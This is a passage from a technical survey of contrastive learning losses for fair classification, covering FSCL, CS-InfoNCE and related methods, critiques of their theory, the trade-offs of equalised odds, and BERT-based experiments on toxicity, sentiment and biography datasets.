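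To see why the negatives matter, suppose an untrained encoder gives every pair of vectors the same similarity. We then add a small component to each vector that marks only its group, raising similarities by 0.02 within a group and lowering them by 0.02 across groups. At a temperature of 0.1, SupCon falls by 0.079 for each of the 12 anchors in the two large cells. Five of their seven positives share their group, but only two of their eight negatives do, so the group marker helps tell positives from negatives. The loss rises by 0.149 for each of the four anchors in the small cells. The total over the batch falls by 0.35, so training would move towards encoding the group.

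FSCL prevents this. Its formula is

$$L_{FSCL} = -\sum_i \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n \in N_g(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_n/\tau}},$$

where P(i) is the set of positives, as in SupCon, and N_g(i) contains the examples with the anchor's group and a different label. The marker brings every negative closer to the anchor, but only some of the positives. The loss rises by 0.114 for each anchor in a large cell and by 0.343 for each in a small one, or 2.74 in total. In any batch, a marker like this leaves an anchor's loss unchanged if all its positives share its group, and raises it otherwise.

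FSCL separates a toxic comment about A from a benign comment about B only indirectly, by pulling the toxic comment about A towards toxic comments about B and pushing those away from benign comments about B.

Unlike SupCon, FSCL also leaves the positives out of the denominator. Under SupCon, an anchor with seven positives can never have a loss below log 7, or 1.95, because all seven appear in the denominator. FSCL has no such floor. If a toxic comment about B has similarity 0.9 to all its positives and 0.1 to its negatives, its loss is −7.3. SupCon's pull towards a positive weakens as that positive's share of the denominator grows, and becomes a push once the share exceeds one in seven. FSCL pulls equally hard towards every positive, however close it is.

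A skewed batch can make FSCL more sensitive to labelling errors. All six toxic anchors about B have the same two negatives, which are copies of a single benign comment. If an annotator had mislabelled that comment, FSCL would push all six anchors away from another toxic comment.

### Group normalisation in FSCL+

Park and colleagues identified cell size as a second source of unfairness. SupCon and FSCL average the loss over each anchor's positives and then sum over anchors, so large cells supply most of the anchors and most of the positives. In the batch, 54% of the pull among toxic comments is between the three comments about B, 43% is between the two groups, and 4% is between the two copies of the comment about A. Park and colleagues argue that the larger cells therefore become more tightly clustered and better separated from the other label, which makes them easier to classify.

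FSCL+ averages within each cell of anchors and within each group of positives:

$$L_{FSCL+} = -\sum_{y,g} \frac{1}{n_{y,g}} \sum_{i \in (y,g)} \sum_{g'} \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P_{g'}(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n \in N_g(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

Here n is the number of vectors in the cell with label y and group g, and P_{g'}(i) is the set of the anchor's positives from group g'. The pull among toxic comments is now 25% within B, 25% within A and 50% between the groups. The cross-group share rises, as equalised odds requires. But a quarter of the pull now joins two copies of the same comment, so the smallest cells have a large influence even when they contain little information.

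Park and colleagues train both versions in two stages.

### Separating examples within a cell

Chi and colleagues leave SupCon unchanged and add a second contrastive term, the conditional supervised InfoNCE loss, or CS-InfoNCE. InfoNCE is a standard contrastive loss in which the anchor's only positive is another version of the same example. For text, Chi and colleagues make that version by, for instance, swapping words or translating the comment into another language and back. The conditional form compares the anchor only with vectors from its own label-group cell:

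$$L_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i - 1} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i,\; k \in \text{cell}(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

The vector z′ᵢ is the anchor's other copy, and Nᵢ is the number of vectors in its cell.

| Anchor | Positive | Negatives under CS-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, A | its own copy | none |
| Toxic, B | its own copy | 4 toxic B |
| Benign, A | its own copy | 4 benign A |
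| Benign, B | its own copy | none |

No pair in this table crosses groups or labels, so the term cannot bring the groups together by itself. Instead, it weakens SupCon's attraction inside each cell. The strength of a pull is how fast the loss falls as the similarity rises, multiplied by the temperature. For a toxic anchor about B, again with an encoder that gives every pair the same similarity, SupCon pulls with strength 0.076 towards each of the seven positives. CS-InfoNCE pushes with strength 0.04 against each of the four copies of the other toxic comments about B. Once the fairness weight λ exceeds 1.9, the anchor therefore moves away from those four, while its pull towards the toxic comment about A is still 0.076. Apart from the anchor's pull towards its own copy, the remaining attraction is between groups. Chi and colleagues tried weights of up to 5 for toxic comments and up to 10 for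 biographies, so their range covers both sides of such a threshold.

FSCL penalises the group marker directly, but CS-InfoNCE can discourage it only indirectly. All the vectors in a cell carry the same marker, so it raises all the similarities in CS-InfoNCE equally and the loss does not change. Adding the marker therefore still lowers the sum of SupCon and CS-InfoNCE by 0.35 for any λ. The indirect effect arises because a vector has a fixed length, and the part that encodes the group cannot help tell the cell's members apart.

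The two terms also conflict. Chi and colleagues describe an ideal case in which all examples with the same label collapse to one point and both losses are zero, but neither loss is zero when there are several positives. In the batch, this collapse would leave SupCon at log 7 for each anchor and CS-InfoNCE at (log 5)/5, or 0.32, for each anchor in a large cell. SupCon favours the collapse and CS-InfoNCE opposes it, so λ sets a compromise between tight label clusters and spread-out cells.

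In two-stage training, the encoder's total loss is

$$L_{sup} + \lambda L_{CS},$$

and in one-stage training the total for the whole model is

$$(1-\gamma)L_{CE} + \gamma L_{sup} + \lambda L_{CS}$$

The same λ has a different effect in each of the two totals. In the one-stage total, SupCon has weight γ, so the within-cell pull in the example reverses at λ = 1.9γ. Chi and colleagues tried γ from 0.1 to 0.9, so this threshold ranges from 0.19 to 1.7. When γ is small, however, cross-entropy has a large weight and can override the contrastive terms' effect on the representation.

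Park and colleagues' version of FSCL for data without task labels resembles CS-InfoNCE with the label removed. The anchor's only positive is its own copy, and its negatives are all the other vectors from its group. For a toxic anchor about B, the negatives are the four copies of other toxic comments about B and the two copies of the benign one. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, interpret the repulsion in FSCL itself as a way of spreading each group's vectors over the representation space. If every group fills the whole space evenly, no region is specific to one group. Their own method enforces this by matching each group's distribution to a common target, without conditioning on the label. It therefore aims for a representation independent of the group altogether, which is a demographic-parity condition.

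### A group term that ignores the label

Before FSCL and CS-InfoNCE, Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, built a fairness term from group membership alone. They compute SupCon twice, once with the task labels and once with the groups in place of the labels, and subtract the group version:

$$L = \alpha L_{CE} + \beta\,(L_{sup} - L_{group})$$

In the group version, a toxic anchor about B has the seven other vectors about B (five toxic and two benign) as positives and the eight vectors about A as negatives. An anchor about A has the seven other vectors about A as positives and the eight about B as negatives. Because of the minus sign, the term pushes apart examples from the same group and pulls together examples from different groups, whatever their labels. Shen and colleagues use each example once, without altered copies, but follow the same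 rule.

If a representation contained no information about the group, any head would flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Chi and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this loss targets demographic parity.

The complete objective is closer to FSCL than its group term suggests. SupCon and its group version have the same denominator, the sum over all other vectors in the batch, so the subtraction cancels it. What remains is

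$$L_{sup} - L_{group} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \left(\operatorname{mean}_{\text{same group}} z_i \cdot z_j - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{same label}} z_i \cdot z_j\right).$$

For the toxic anchor about B, both averages run over seven vectors. The five toxic vectors about B appear in both, so they cancel, and the anchor moves towards the two toxic vectors about A and away from the two benign vectors about B. FSCL has the same cross-group positives and the same negatives, and the group marker raises both losses by 2.74. The cancellation depends on SupCon and the group term having equal weights. If the group term had a larger weight, it would pull toxic comments about B towards benign comments about A, which FSCL never does. Even at equal weights, the contrastive part does not directly separate these two kinds of comments.

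In a later paper, *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues stressed that the training objective should be aligned with the fairness target.

### Changing only the positives

Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, work with tables of personal data, such as income or credit records, and change only how they sample positives. Each example from the privileged group with the favourable label gets one random partner from the unprivileged group with that label. Every other example gets a partner from its own cell. The negatives are the examples with the other label, and the total loss is

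$$L = \alpha L_{CE} + L_{sup}.$$

In the batch of comments, the favourable label would be "benign", since benign comments stay online. Suppose group A is privileged. A benign anchor about either group then has another benign vector, one about B, as its positive and the eight toxic vectors as negatives. A toxic anchor has another toxic vector about its own group as its positive and the eight benign vectors as negatives.

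Only benign comments have a cross-group positive, so at best the rule addresses the false positive rate but not the true positive rate. In lending, the rule corresponds to equal opportunity. Tayebi and colleagues motivate it in those terms but measure demographic parity.

Pairing most examples within their own cell also makes the group useful. Adding the group marker to the batch lowers this loss by 1.17, more than three times the drop for SupCon. Tayebi and colleagues' own mathematics agrees. They derive that the information shared by two paired representations is

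$$I(Z;Z^+) = I(Z;Y) + (1-\pi)\,I(Z;S \mid Y),$$

where π is the proportion of cross-group pairs and I(Z; S | Y) measures how much the representation reveals about the group once the label is known. Minimising the contrastive loss increases the left side, and so encourages both terms on the right. Their theorem nevertheless states that training maximises I(Z; Y) minus the second term. The sign in the theorem contradicts the derivation, so any improvement in fairness must come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the cross-group pairs themselves.

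The printed formula counts every example with the anchor's label as a positive, including those outside the sampled pair. Read literally, it is ordinary SupCon, and the pairing rule affects only which examples enter the batch.

*FairNet* also changes the positives, but makes all of them cross-group. The anchor is a minority-group example, the positive is a majority-group example with the same label, and the negative has a different label and can come from either group. The group marker pushes the positive away from the anchor. It pushes a majority-group negative away by the same amount and brings a minority-group negative closer, so it can never lower the loss. The rule applies to every label, as equalised odds requires. *FairNet* also treats the majority's representation as the one to copy, on the reasoning that the encoder has probably learned it better.

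### Keeping the sexes apart on purpose

All these losses are designed to remove group differences within a label. *Fairness-aware supervised hierarchical contrastive semantic learning for sexual dimorphism analysis* (Ko, Parsa and colleagues, 2026) instead preserves them. Its method, FairHICON, predicts cancer survival and asthma from gene activity, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

Ko and colleagues give two reasons why a model might perform differently for men and women. One is imbalanced training data, which can lead a model to use sex as a shortcut. The other is biology. Asthma, for example, is more common in boys during childhood but affects women more often and more severely after puberty. They argue that if a disease works differently in the two sexes, forcing both sexes into one representation erases the difference and disadvantages the sex with fewer patients.

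FairHICON passes each patient's data through an encoder shared by both sexes and another specific to the patient's sex. The two outputs take the place of altered copies. A two-level loss then arranges the vectors:

- At the first level, all vectors with the same outcome are positives, whatever the sex, and those with the other outcome are negatives. The loss averages within each subgroup, as FSCL+ does.
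- At the second level, only vectors from the same subgroup are positives: same outcome, same sex and same type of encoder. All others are negatives, including vectors of the opposite sex with the same outcome.

If we treat the eight comments as patients and ignore the two types of encoder, each anchor's second-level positives are the other vectors in its cell, and its negatives are the vectors in the other three cells. A toxic anchor about B then has five positives and ten negatives, two of which come from toxic comments about A. The group marker lowers this loss for every anchor, the opposite of its effect on FSCL.

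Negatives that come too close receive extra weight. If a negative a is more similar to the anchor u than the anchor's subgroup average c is, its weight in the denominator becomes

$$w = e^{\alpha\,(z_u \cdot z_a - z_u \cdot c)},$$

and otherwise it is 1. The factor α is smaller for negatives with the same outcome than for those with the other outcome. With factors of 2 and 10, chosen here only for illustration, a negative that exceeds the average by 0.2 gets a weight of 1.5 if it shares the outcome and 7.4 if it does not. The sexes therefore separate, but the boundary between disease and health has priority. Training also begins with the first level alone for 500 passes through the data, and then raises the weight of the second level gradually over the next 500.

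Under Ko and colleagues' definitions, the second level pushes men and women with the same outcome apart even in the output of the shared encoder, which is supposed to capture only what the sexes have in common. FairHICON also needs a patient's sex to choose an encoder at prediction time, which is reasonable in a clinic but not allowed in Chi and colleagues' setting. Equalised odds is a condition on predictions, so separated representations neither violate nor guarantee it. Equal error rates then depend on how well the head learns from each sex's data.

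### Batches with too few examples per cell

CS-InfoNCE contributed nothing for the toxic comment about A or the benign comment about B, because each was the only comment in its cell. The comment's two copies are then the only vectors compared, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. This is a minor problem when there are only four cells. In Chi and colleagues' toxicity data, 28% of the training comments are toxic and 38% mention Black identity. If toxicity and mentions of Black identity were unrelated, the smallest cell would hold 11% of the data, and a comment from it would be the only one from that cell in a batch of 32 about 3% of the time.

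The problem is serious when there are many labels. Chi and colleagues also classify biographies into 28 occupations and two genders, which makes 56 cells, and they tried batches of 32 to 256 biographies.

| Biographies in the batch | Vectors | Average vectors per cell | Biographies alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 1.1 | 57% |
| 256 | 512 | 9.1 | 1% |

If all cells are equally common, as the last column assumes, more than half of a batch of 32 adds nothing to the fairness term. Raising λ does not help, because it multiplies a contribution of zero. Real occupations vary in size, so the problem is worst in the rarest cells. A biography from a cell with 0.1% of the data is the only one from its cell 97% of the time in a batch of 32, and still 77% of the time in a batch of 256.

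The same shortage also affects SupCon and FSCL, but differently. With 56 equal cells and a batch of 32 biographies, an anchor has no positive of the opposite gender 57% of the time. For those anchors, neither loss pulls the two genders together.

Larger batches help but need more memory. Chi and colleagues reached a batch size of 256 with gradient caching, which processes the batch in pieces while still computing the loss over all of it. For groups defined by several attributes at once, they suggest that future work use a memory bank, a store of vectors from earlier batches that can supply missing negatives. Nicollier and colleagues skip any group with a single example in the batch when they compute their group term, but a second term, which ignores groups, still covers every example.

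Another option is to choose what goes into the batch. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) samples matching pairs of photographs evenly from every demographic group. It then tries using only negatives from the anchor's own group, or only the ten of these most similar to the anchor. The label in face recognition is a person's identity, and each person belongs to one group, so an anchor and its positives always come from the same group. Same-group negatives stop the encoder from using group membership to tell the anchor from its negatives, but the loss does not actively remove group information.

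When labels occur in both groups, balancing the batch is enough to change what SupCon encourages. If the batch of eight comments had two from each cell, encoding the group marker would raise the SupCon loss by 0.56 in total instead of lowering it by 0.35. Every anchor would have more positives from the other group than from its own, so encoding the group would separate it from most of them. Every anchor would also have at least one negative under CS-InfoNCE. With 56 cells, two examples from each require a batch of 112.

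## What theory shows about when disparity falls and what it costs

In the batch of eight comments, the SupCon loss fell when every vector carried a marker of its group. Park and colleagues prove a broader version of this result, which suggests that SupCon causes disparity. Chi and colleagues prove a result in which SupCon helps to remove group information. The two proofs measure group information differently, and Park and colleagues' proof applies only early in training.

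### Why learning the group can lower SupCon

Park and colleagues' theorem concerns an idealised dataset with as many groups as labels, all equally common. Each label has its own dominant group, which supplies r times as many of that label's examples as any other group does, and r must exceed the square of the number of labels. With two labels, r could be 5, giving five toxic comments about group B for each one about group A, and the reverse for benign comments. The theorem compares two moments in training and concludes that the SupCon loss is lower at the one where the representation contains more information about the group.

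The proof assumes that learning the group makes vectors from the same group more similar and vectors from different groups less similar, by about the same proportion. SupCon's denominator adds up the anchor's similarities to all other examples. With two groups, about half of these examples come from the anchor's own group, so the increases and decreases cancel. They do not cancel among the positives when most of them come from one group. For example, six toxic comments, five about B and one about A, form ten pairs within B and five pairs across groups. The average similarity to positives therefore rises, and the loss falls.

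Park and colleagues present the link between group information and similarity as a conjecture, and it does not always hold. Suppose half of group A sits at the top of a circle and half at the bottom, while group B is split between left and right. A vector's position then fully determines its group. Yet the average dot product is zero both within and across groups, as it would be if both groups were spread evenly over all four points.

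The proof also requires an anchor to be almost as similar to the other group as to its own. In the biased dataset, most examples from the anchor's group share its label, so an encoder that has learned to separate the labels no longer meets this requirement. The proof covers only moments early in training, although the theorem is stated for any two moments.

The theorem measures I(Z; S), the total information that the representation Z contains about the group S, whereas equalised odds concerns I(Z; S | Y), the information that remains once the label Y is known. At r = 5, the label alone provides 0.35 of the 1 bit needed to identify the group. A representation that encodes only the label therefore contains 0.35 bits about the group, although every head trained on it satisfies equalised odds. The theorem identifies a real incentive, but that incentive does not always produce a larger equalised-odds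 gap. On celebrity photographs, Park and colleagues measured a larger gap for SupCon than for cross-entropy in only five of nine tasks.

### Chi and colleagues' bound on group information

Chi and colleagues work with the conditional quantity. If I(Z; S | Y) is zero, no head can produce predictions that depend on the group once the label is known. To bound it, they use Z′, the representation of an altered copy of the same comment. Mutual information is a drop in entropy H, the uncertainty about a variable, so

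$$I(Z';Z \mid Y) = H(Z \mid Y) - H(Z \mid Z',Y),$$
$$I(Z';Z \mid S,Y) = H(Z \mid S,Y) - H(Z \mid Z',S,Y).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping gives

$$D = \big[H(Z \mid Y) - H(Z \mid S,Y)\big] - \big[H(Z \mid Z',Y) - H(Z \mid Z',S,Y)\big],$$

where D is the difference between the two mutual-information terms. The first bracket is I(Z; S | Y), the quantity of interest. The second is the group information in a comment's representation that its copy does not already reveal. It cannot be negative and, if entropies are never negative, it cannot exceed H(Z | Z′, Y). Chi and colleagues assume that this last entropy is at most a small number ε. Then

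$$D \;\le\; I(Z;S \mid Y) \;\le\; D + \varepsilon.$$

The paper's lemma has D − ε on the left, which is looser than necessary. Training should therefore lower I(Z′; Z | Y) and raise I(Z′; Z | S, Y) to remove group information.

Suppose an encoder maps toxic comments to a few points, always maps a comment and its copy to the same point, and receives equal numbers of comments about each group. Three arrangements show how the terms, measured in bits, behave.

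| Toxic comments | I(Z′; Z \| Y) | I(Z′; Z \| S, Y) | Group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on two points, B on two others | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both groups spread evenly over the same four points | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All on one point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second arrangement removes group information by mixing the groups, and the third by erasing every difference among toxic comments.

The bound is only useful if ε is much smaller than the 1 bit that identifies the group. Suppose there are four points, and a comment's copy lands on the same point as the comment 92.5% of the time and on each of the other three 2.5% of the time. Even with alignment this close, H(Z | Z′, Y) is 0.50 bits. If training drove D to zero, the lemma would still allow half of the group information to remain.

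The assumption about entropies is more serious. The entropy of a discrete variable is never negative, but representations are vectors of real numbers, and the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. Suppose a toxic comment's representation is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 for group A and between 0.05 and 0.1 for group B. Suppose also that swapping words removes whatever revealed the group, so the copy's representation lands at random between 0 and 0.1. The entropy of Z given Z′ is then log₂ 0.1, or −3.3 bits, which is below any positive ε, so the lemma's condition holds. Both mutual-information terms are zero, and the lemma implies that almost no group information remains, yet the representation reveals the group completely. Storing numbers with finite precision makes the entropies non-negative again, but a small ε then requires the copy's representation to determine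 the original's almost to the last digit.

The link from the lemma to SupCon adds a third assumption. Chi and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z';Z \mid Y) \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p(z' \mid z, y),$$

where the average runs over vectors drawn independently from the same label. They then assume that the similarity of two vectors is proportional to p(z′ | z, y), the probability that one is the altered copy of the other. Under that assumption, SupCon lowers the bound by making all examples with the same label more similar. But similarity can rise for every pair at once, whereas probabilities must add up to one.

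The bound also conflicts with the alignment assumption. If a copy almost always lands near its original, p(z′ | z, y) is close to zero for two unrelated toxic comments, so its negative logarithm is large. With the four points and 92.5% agreement, the true value of I(Z′; Z | Y) is 1.5 bits and the bound is 4.0. As agreement approaches 100%, the true value approaches 2 bits and the bound grows without limit. The bound can be small for well-aligned copies only if all examples with the same label sit at nearly the same point.

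The lemma gives a reason why the two contrastive terms could reduce disparity, but a low training loss does not prove that little group information remains.

### Class collapse and equalised odds on training data

In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove that the SupCon loss reaches its minimum if and only if all examples with the same label map to one point and the points for different labels are evenly spaced. With two labels, the points lie on opposite sides of the sphere. The proof assumes equally common labels, enough dimensions, and an encoder that can place each example anywhere. Graf and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy when the representations have bounded length.

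In the batch of eight comments, collapse gives every positive pair a similarity of 1 and every negative pair a similarity of −1. Toxic comments about A and B then have identical representations, so any head gives them identical scores. Equalised odds holds on the training data without a fairness term in the loss, and I(Z; S | Y) is zero.

Collapse also shows why Park and colleagues' theorem cannot hold for every pair of moments. Labels are equally common in their idealised dataset, so Graf and colleagues' theorem applies to it. At r = 5, the collapsed representation contains 0.35 bits about the group. A representation with a separate point for each label-group cell contains 1 bit but has a higher loss. The group can therefore be a useful shortcut early in training even though the representation that minimises the loss does not separate groups within a label.

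When there are two labels and each group has examples of both, FSCL and SupCon have the same minimum, where all positives have similarity 1 and all negatives have similarity −1. Their effects on disparity can therefore differ only because real training stops before reaching that minimum or because the model is applied to new data.

Adding a loss that separates examples with the same label changes the minimum. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analyse SupCon mixed with ordinary InfoNCE. They prove that every minimum lies on a path between full collapse and an arrangement in which all examples are equally far apart. On this path, two examples with the same label have the same similarity whether or not they share a group. A head that scores each example by its similarity to the label averages therefore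 gives examples with the same label equal scores in both groups, even without collapse. The theorem requires almost as many dimensions as training examples, which would mean 25,953 for Chi and colleagues' toxicity data. However, Lee and colleagues found the same patterns in experiments with fewer dimensions.

CS-InfoNCE goes further because it compares examples only within a cell. Lee and colleagues consider a related loss that compares examples only within a label. Used alone, such a loss can place examples with the same label further apart than examples with different labels. With four examples per label, for instance, their loss has a minimum where the similarity is −1/3 between examples with the same label and 0 between examples with different labels. The weight of CS-InfoNCE relative to SupCon therefore affects accuracy as well as fairness.

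### Why the equality does not carry over to test data

Networks come close to collapse on their training data. Graf and colleagues trained an image network with SupCon on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The network's loss was 824.731, against a theoretical minimum of 824.487, and five times as much training lowered it to 824.523.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several networks on five image datasets with cross-entropy until the training error was zero, then measured the spread of representations around their label averages. The spread usually shrank towards zero on training images but remained substantial on test images in every case. They point out that full collapse on test data cannot be expected for every size of training set, because a network trained on ten examples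 would then classify as well as the inputs allow.

Any classifier that labels every training example correctly satisfies equalised odds on the training data, whether or not its representations have collapsed. A prediction penalty computed from decisions would then be zero, and one computed from confident scores would be close to zero, so neither could do much to reduce errors that appear only on new comments.

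Hui and colleagues also define a weaker kind of test collapse, in which each new example is mapped to one of the training points but not necessarily the correct one. Even this would not reduce disparity. For example, if 20% of new toxic comments about A and 40% of those about B were mapped to the benign point, the true positive rates would be 0.80 and 0.60.

When Hui and colleagues increased a CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread on test images fell, while the spread on training images rose because they stopped each run at the same loss. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, suggests, based on this result, that test collapse may come closer as training sets grow. If the same holds within each label-group cell, rare cells will stay furthest from collapse and the gap will reappear there, though neither work tests this.

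### The cost of equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues base their argument that equalised odds can worsen performance on each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the true positive rate a classifier reaches at each false positive rate as the decision threshold moves. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 10% of benign comments about each group, while catching 80% of toxic comments about group A but only 60% of those about group B. Equal rates then require better detection for B or worse detection for A.

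Hardt and colleagues work out which rates a developer can reach without retraining a classifier, by keeping, reversing or randomly changing its decisions separately for each group. For each group, the reachable pairs of rates fill a four-sided region whose corners are the pairs obtained by flagging nothing, flagging everything, keeping every decision and reversing every decision. A pair shared by both groups must lie in both regions, and in the example no point in B's region comes close to A's pair of rates.

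The table gives the fewest errors possible under each condition for the 1,000 comments about A and 500 about B, 20% of them toxic. Each pair lists the false positive rate first.

| Condition | Rates for A | Rates for B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.60 | 200 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.075, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.60 | 220 |
| Equalised odds | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.60 | 240 |
| Equalised odds, after detection for B improves | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.80 | 180 |

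Without retraining, equalised odds requires levelling down and adds 40 errors, all of them missed abuse about group A. To reach the shared rates, the developer would have to randomly drop about 26% of the flags on comments about A and flag about 3% of the unflagged ones. Equal opportunity adds half as many errors because group A's false positive rate can fall along with its true positive rate. In the last row, accuracy and fairness both improve.

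A training method can in principle reach the last row, because it can change the scores themselves. How close it gets depends on why the classifier does worse on B. If B's toxic comments are rare in the training data, giving them more weight may help. If they are harder to judge from the text alone, no loss function can supply the missing information. Hardt and colleagues also prove that the best classifier satisfying equalised odds can be derived from the best unconstrained predictor by adjusting its outputs for each group afterwards. A training penalty can therefore beat that adjustment only when the model predicts less well than its inputs allow or, as in Chi and colleagues' setting, when the system does not know the group at decision time.

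### The conflict with calibration

Equalised odds can also change what a score means. A score is calibrated within a group if 70% of that group's comments scored 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score. Hardt and colleagues report a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy a condition equivalent to equalised odds.

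Averages show why. In a group with base rate p, a calibrated score has average p. Suppose that both groups also have the same average score u among toxic comments and the same average v among benign ones. Then in each group

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v = p, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(u - v - 1) + v = 0.$$

If two groups have different base rates, both equations can hold only when v = 0 and u = 1, which describes a perfect classifier. The averages u and v are the soft rates that a prediction penalty equalises, so when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have zero penalty and be calibrated in both groups. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when scores are calibrated, so part of the conflict between the two loss terms is unavoidable.

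Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for comments about both group A and group B. If 20% of the comments about A and 40% of the comments about B are toxic, 67% of its flags are correct for A and 84% for B. A moderator who assumes that a flag means the same risk for both groups will be wrong about at least one of them. This matters most when people use the score as a probability, for example to price a loan.

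### When the labels are biased

All of these results treat the recorded label as the truth. If annotators overlook abuse aimed at group B, equalised odds on their labels differs from equalised odds on real toxicity. A fairness constraint can then recover accuracy lost to the biased labels.

Suppose there are 100 comments about each of two groups, A and B, and 50 of each 100 look toxic. In both groups, 80% of the toxic-looking comments are toxic, and so are 20% of the rest. The most accurate rule flags every toxic-looking comment, and it is right 80% of the time for both groups. Now suppose annotators miss half of the toxic comments about B, chosen at random. Only 40% of B's toxic-looking comments are then labelled toxic, so a classifier trained for accuracy on these labels does best by flagging no comments about B.

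| Condition on recorded labels | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy, A | True accuracy, B | True accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | 67.5% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

Requiring equal opportunity restores the best rule. Because the annotators missed toxic comments at random, the ones they labelled toxic are a fair sample, and the best rule catches 80% of the recorded toxic comments in both groups. A rule that ignores abuse of group B catches none of that group's recorded toxic comments, so it violates equal opportunity.

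Equalised odds helps group B but harms group A. The overlooked comments now count as benign, so the best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 0.40 for B and 0.20 for A. The classifier has to make extra mistakes about A to equalise the rates. A test set with the same biased labels would rank the three classifiers in the wrong order, with the unconstrained one first.

The direction of the annotators' errors determines which of the two rates in equalised odds is useful. If they had instead marked random benign comments about B as toxic, the false positive rates would still have been accurate, but the true positive rates would have been distorted. If their errors depended on what a comment looks like, neither rate would be reliable. The example also assumes that both groups have the same base rate and equally informative text. Hardt and colleagues call their condition "oblivious" because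 it depends only on the joint statistics of labels, groups and predictions. Those statistics would be identical if B's toxic-looking comments really were toxic only 40% of the time, so calculating the gap cannot show which situation holds.

Collapse makes biased labels more harmful. To collapse on the training data, a network must move each mislabelled toxic comment to the point shared by benign comments, far from correctly labelled comments that closely resemble it. Graf and colleagues found that SupCon needs disproportionately more training steps than cross-entropy as the share of randomly flipped labels grows, which suggests some resistance to memorising errors. However, they did not concentrate the flipped labels in one group.

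Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, tested how labels biased against one group affect models trained with cross-entropy. They used eye photographs, skin images and chest X-rays, relabelled 25% of one group's unhealthy training cases as healthy, and tested on correct labels. They covered six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with ten runs each. Models saved early in training mostly matched models trained on clean labels. After 200 passes through the data, F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was lower for the mislabelled group in all six combinations and for the other group in four. For race in the chest X-rays, the representations contained less group information late in training, but test performance still differed between white and non-white patients.

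## Experiments on text classification

Most tests of these methods on text date from 2021 and 2022 and use BERT, Google's 2018 language model, or encoders of similar age. They rely on a few datasets and a gap formula that was unnecessary for the earlier examples.

### The datasets and the gap

Chi and colleagues used two datasets, Jigsaw and Bias-in-Bios. Jigsaw contains online comments with toxicity ratings. They kept the 42,906 comments that mention race or ethnicity, labelled a comment toxic if its rating was at least 0.5, and grouped comments by whether they mention Black identity. Bias-in-Bios has 393,423 short biographies from the web, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. The groups are men and women, inferred from pronouns that the researchers then removed from the text.

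Shen and colleagues also used the biographies, along with a set of tweets called Moji. The tweet task is to predict positive or negative sentiment, and the groups are African American English and Standard American English. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of the positive ones are in African American English and 80% of the negative ones are in Standard American English. The 8,000 test tweets are balanced.

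All three papers by Shen and colleagues compute the gap as a root mean square over labels:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{y,A}-\mathrm{TPR}_{y,B}\right)^2}$$

The true positive rate for a label is the share of examples with that label that the model classifies correctly. With two labels, these rates cover both halves of equalised odds. The toxicity classifier with differences of 0.20 and 0.10 would have a gap of 0.16.

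With 28 labels, equalised odds requires more than the formula measures. A model that mistakes 20% of female surgeons for nurses and 20% of male surgeons for physicians has no gap on surgeons, although its errors depend on gender. The formula also weights every occupation equally, however rare. The training set contains only 88 female rappers, so the test set probably contains about 34, and chance could easily move their rate by 8 percentage points.

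### The first contrastive results

In 2021, Shen and colleagues tested the loss that adds SupCon on class labels and subtracts SupCon on group labels. They kept large pretrained encoders frozen (DeepMoji for tweets, BERT for biographies) and trained two small layers on top. A third dataset, for hate speech detection, groups tweets by whether the author is over 29. The study compared the loss with plain cross-entropy and two existing methods. Adversarial training adds networks that predict the group from the representation, and trains the model to make their predictions fail. Iterative null-space projection finds a direction in the representation that predicts the group, removes it, and repeats.

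Each entry in the table gives accuracy and then the gap, both in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Tweet sentiment | Hate speech | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 / 40.2 | 85.0 / 18.0 | 82.2 / 16.7 |
| Null-space projection | 72.8 / 36.8 | 83.8 / 13.4 | 79.4 / 15.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5 / 30.6 | 84.0 / 17.3 | 79.7 / 16.8 |
| Contrastive, one-stage | 75.8 / 13.9 | 83.6 / 13.5 | 81.7 / 16.8 |
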